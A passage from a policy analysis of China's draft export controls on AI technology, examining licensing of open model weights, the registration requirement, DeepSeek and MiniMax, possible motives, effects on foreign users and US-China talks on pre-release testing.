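Unlike American export rules, which exempt published weights, the draft would require developers to get a licence before publishing them. Officials could therefore intervene before publication, when Khawam says export controls can work best. But they don't plan to use that power much. The ministry says companies that open-source AI technology should be able to export it practically as soon as they file.

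But the licence requirement matters even if every application succeeds. The government could slow down open releases just by ending automatic approval. It could also attach conditions, such as a test of what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it. Neither the European Union nor the United States could impose that condition as directly on the companies that make most of the strongest open-weight models.

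### DeepSeek, MiniMax and the registration form

The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November. As of early December, it appears to have published neither a final version nor any changes to the draft. But one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list, including exports they had already started.

The form covers basic details of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. These details suit the sale of a factory process better than the publication of weights, where the recipient could be anyone and the price is zero. The main items the ministry lists do not include safety tests, safeguards or a plan for handling misuse. The ministry says it aims to understand the demand for exports, manage them better and guard against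 potential risks.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan notes that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The post is good evidence that Beijing wanted people to believe exports would continue, but weaker evidence of what officials had examined. It is odd to describe the companies as obtaining rights if registration only means filing information, but if the ministry can refuse registration, it is already working as a licence.

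Either way, the two companies were already in foreign markets. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the registration requirement was in force. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered, but the interim rules did not stop it from releasing one of the strongest open-weight models.

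### Safety, industry or bargaining power

The ministry justifies the controls partly on safety grounds, warning that non-state groups could use AI-made malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. This fits the two hacking entries and Xi's speech. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) also describes growing concern in Beijing about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. But the draft would grant an automatic licence for public release of the weights, with no questions about testing, which a government worried mainly about misuse would be unlikely to do.

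Industrial advantage explains more of the list than safety does. The same draft restricts methods for making solar panels, which are no use in cyberattacks, and its AI entries include chip design and high-speed links for computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who openly give preventing the outflow of core technologies as one purpose. In July 2025 China added several battery technologies to the catalogue, which CSET took as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. The ministry also promises to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced. That policy fits protecting a lead better than it fits safety, although controlling an old model does achieve little once better ones are freely available.

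Model weights do not reveal how a company trained the model or how to design a chip. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that open AI models reinforce China's industrial dominance. If that is right, letting companies publish weights while guarding chip designs is consistent with protecting China's industry.

The draft also gives China bargaining power. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is still letting models out but is making clear that it can stop them. The ministry denies targeting any country, but it promises easier exports for some cooperation between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A country's relations with Beijing could therefore affect what it receives.

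These motives can coexist, and officials in different ministries may care about different ones. The treatment of open weights best fits the pursuit of industrial advantage, with the option of using access as leverage later. The final rules will be better evidence of motive than the ministry's statements. If they require tests before publication, safety will seem a more serious aim. If they favour some recipients over others regardless of testing, bargaining power will be the better explanation.

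### What foreign users could lose

Thorbecke thinks a cut-off would hurt the foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models even more than it would hurt China's AI industry. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expected wide adoption of these models to change who relies on whom for technology. They urged policymakers to act only after studying how people deploy the models.

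A ban would affect only future models, because copies of the existing ones would keep working. Foreign users would gradually fall behind unless developers elsewhere released comparable new models. Those users might also have to fix faults in the old models themselves.

Some deployers would switch to using Chinese models online, which the draft does not restrict. This would restore some oversight, but a Chinese company would exercise it under Chinese law, and foreign researchers could not examine the new models' weights. A hospital that chose open weights to keep patient records on its own machines would lose that protection if it switched.

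Foreign companies can reduce this risk by testing a replacement before they need one. They have less reason to worry about the licence for installing a model on a customer's servers if they can download the same weights. The licence matters more for closed models.

### Talks with the United States

The autumn talks between the United States and China produced no publicly known agreement on open weights. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Washington as choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of its controls on chips and computing power, with a middle path more likely. A transactional approach could cover open weights, but either government could also trade away safety measures for concessions on chips or solar panels.

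The Chinese ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. The American review of new models reportedly excludes open-weight models, and China's draft would license them automatically. Both governments would have to change their policies before they could offer each other much on open weights.

A modest agreement might commit each country to have its most capable open-weight models tested for misuse before publication, and to share the results. This would be easier to verify than a similar promise about closed models, because American officials could download a published Chinese model, repeat the tests and check the reported results, and Chinese officials could do the same with American models. These checks would come too late to stop a release, but a government that discovered a false report would know not to trust the next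 one.
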